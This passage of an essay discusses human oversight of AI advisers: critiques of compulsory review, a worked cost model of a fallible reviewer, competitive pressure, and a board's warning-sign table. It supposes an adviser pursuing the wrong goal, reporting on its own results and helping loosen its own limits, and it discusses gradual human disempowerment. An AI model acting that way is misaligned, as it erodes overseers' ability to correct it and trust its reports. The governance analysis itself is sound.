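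He wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

One explanation for why overseers fail is that organisations give them an impossible job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Overseers need to know that they may override the system, practise on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and have the relevant information when they decide. They also need to be able to override it without damaging their careers, which could be difficult where managers reward speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise calls the design of the overseer's work a neglected part of the problem.

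There is also some evidence that oversight can work. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and Machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they were better at using information it didn't have.

These replies show that oversight can work, but a rule requiring it doesn't create the conditions for it. Green is therefore right to demand evidence, which a company can gather by planting errors in the system's outputs and hiding its recommendations from reviewers. But his criticism applies only to people who check individual outputs, not to a board's power to change a system's goals, limit its use or replace it.

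### When a weaker judge is worth keeping

If the adviser is better than the people who check it, their overrides will usually make decisions worse. *Man and Machine* reviews an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Most of the evidence supports this, so an organisation that keeps a human check should expect the check to cause some ordinary mistakes.

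Suppose the wholesaler's adviser writes 10,000 quotations a year and gets 2% of them wrong, at a cost of £100 each. A reviewer paid £30,000 catches a fifth of these mistakes but spoils 3% of the good quotations, also at £100 each. There is also a 10% chance each year of a serious failure. For example, after an update the adviser might start charging for one valve when the customer has ordered a box. Such a failure would cost £1 million if nobody stopped it, and the reviewer would stop it 70% of the time.

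| Per year | Adviser alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 200 | 454 |
| Cost of ordinary mistakes | £20,000 | £45,400 |
| Reviewer's pay | – | £30,000 |
| Expected cost of a serious failure | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| Total | £120,000 | £105,400 |

The reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes and still saves the firm £14,600 a year on average. She isn't worth her pay if the chance of a serious failure is below about 8% a year, or if she would catch fewer than about 55% of such failures. The firm can do better by letting her stop only quotations that would lose more than £5,000. She then can't spoil the ordinary ones, and the total cost falls to £80,000. In a hospital, the spoiled decisions would injure patients, so the check would have to prevent something much worse to be justified.

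A weaker reviewer can also be worth keeping when the adviser has the wrong goal. Suppose the adviser earns a margin of £105 per order and the reviewer earns £100, but the adviser's prices drive away one more customer in every hundred orders. If each lost customer would have been worth £2,000 in later years, the adviser gains the firm £5 per order now and loses it an average of £20 per order later. A comparison of margins would still count the reviewer's changes as mistakes. Green would say that the firm should correct the adviser's goal instead of relying on overrides. He is right once somebody has noticed the problem, and the reviewer's disagreements are one way to notice it.

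### Rivals, and rule-makers who use AI

All this costs money that a rival might not spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly to become uncompetitive. Dixon's simulation gives a rough idea of the stakes. With a perfect AI, £100 grows to about £181 in ten years under his policy and £235 without it. With a fragile one, it grows to £172 under the policy and shrinks to £78 without it. A cautious firm therefore does better if its rivals' AI fails, provided it survives until then. It can improve its chances of surviving by restricting only the few decisions where a failure would be ruinous. If AI keeps working well, only a rule that also binds its rivals would remove the disadvantage.

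The second difficulty is that the people who set the limits use the adviser too. Oberman adds that a cap on influence blocks good advice as well as bad, so those people will often have a defensible reason to loosen it. A board can set the limits before it starts using the adviser, and require any later change to be set out in a paper written without AI and reviewed by an auditor who doesn't use the adviser. These rules slow the drift toward looser limits, but the board can repeal them.

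### Beyond the single firm

Kulveit and colleagues make four kinds of proposal for society as a whole. They would measure the loss of human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing revenue from AI progressively. They would strengthen people's influence through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent their interests. They also call for research on how to keep whole systems of people and AI serving human interests.

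They expect the limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind others. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Governments have made more progress on compulsory human oversight, which Green criticises, than on the other measures, but the EU's version for high-risk AI is not yet in force. Measurement so far relies mostly on figures that companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's index, which doesn't track major decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite no trial of the tax or the AI delegates.

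### Signs that call for a review

A board can act before a full investigation. Any of the following signs justifies a review of the decisions concerned, starting with the action listed beside it.

| Warning sign | First action |
|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the adviser's error rate in the past year | Have people decide a random sample of cases without it |
| Most people write "no view" before they see the advice | Train them, or openly delegate the decision with an end date |
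| One person makes most of the overrides | Train a second person before the first one leaves |
| A task has moved from people to AI and no one can say who agreed | Put the change to the board, to approve or reverse |
| The adviser writes the only report on its own results | Get figures from the accounts, customers or an outside auditor |
| The estimated time to replace the adviser has grown since last year | Run one branch without it and renegotiate the contract |
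| Managers cite a rival's speed as a reason for shorter reviews | Keep the current reviews until they can also show an error rate |
| Refusals rise but complaints don't | Contact a random sample of the people refused |
| The adviser helped to draft a proposal to loosen its own limits | Have people who don't use it rewrite the proposal from the original evidence |
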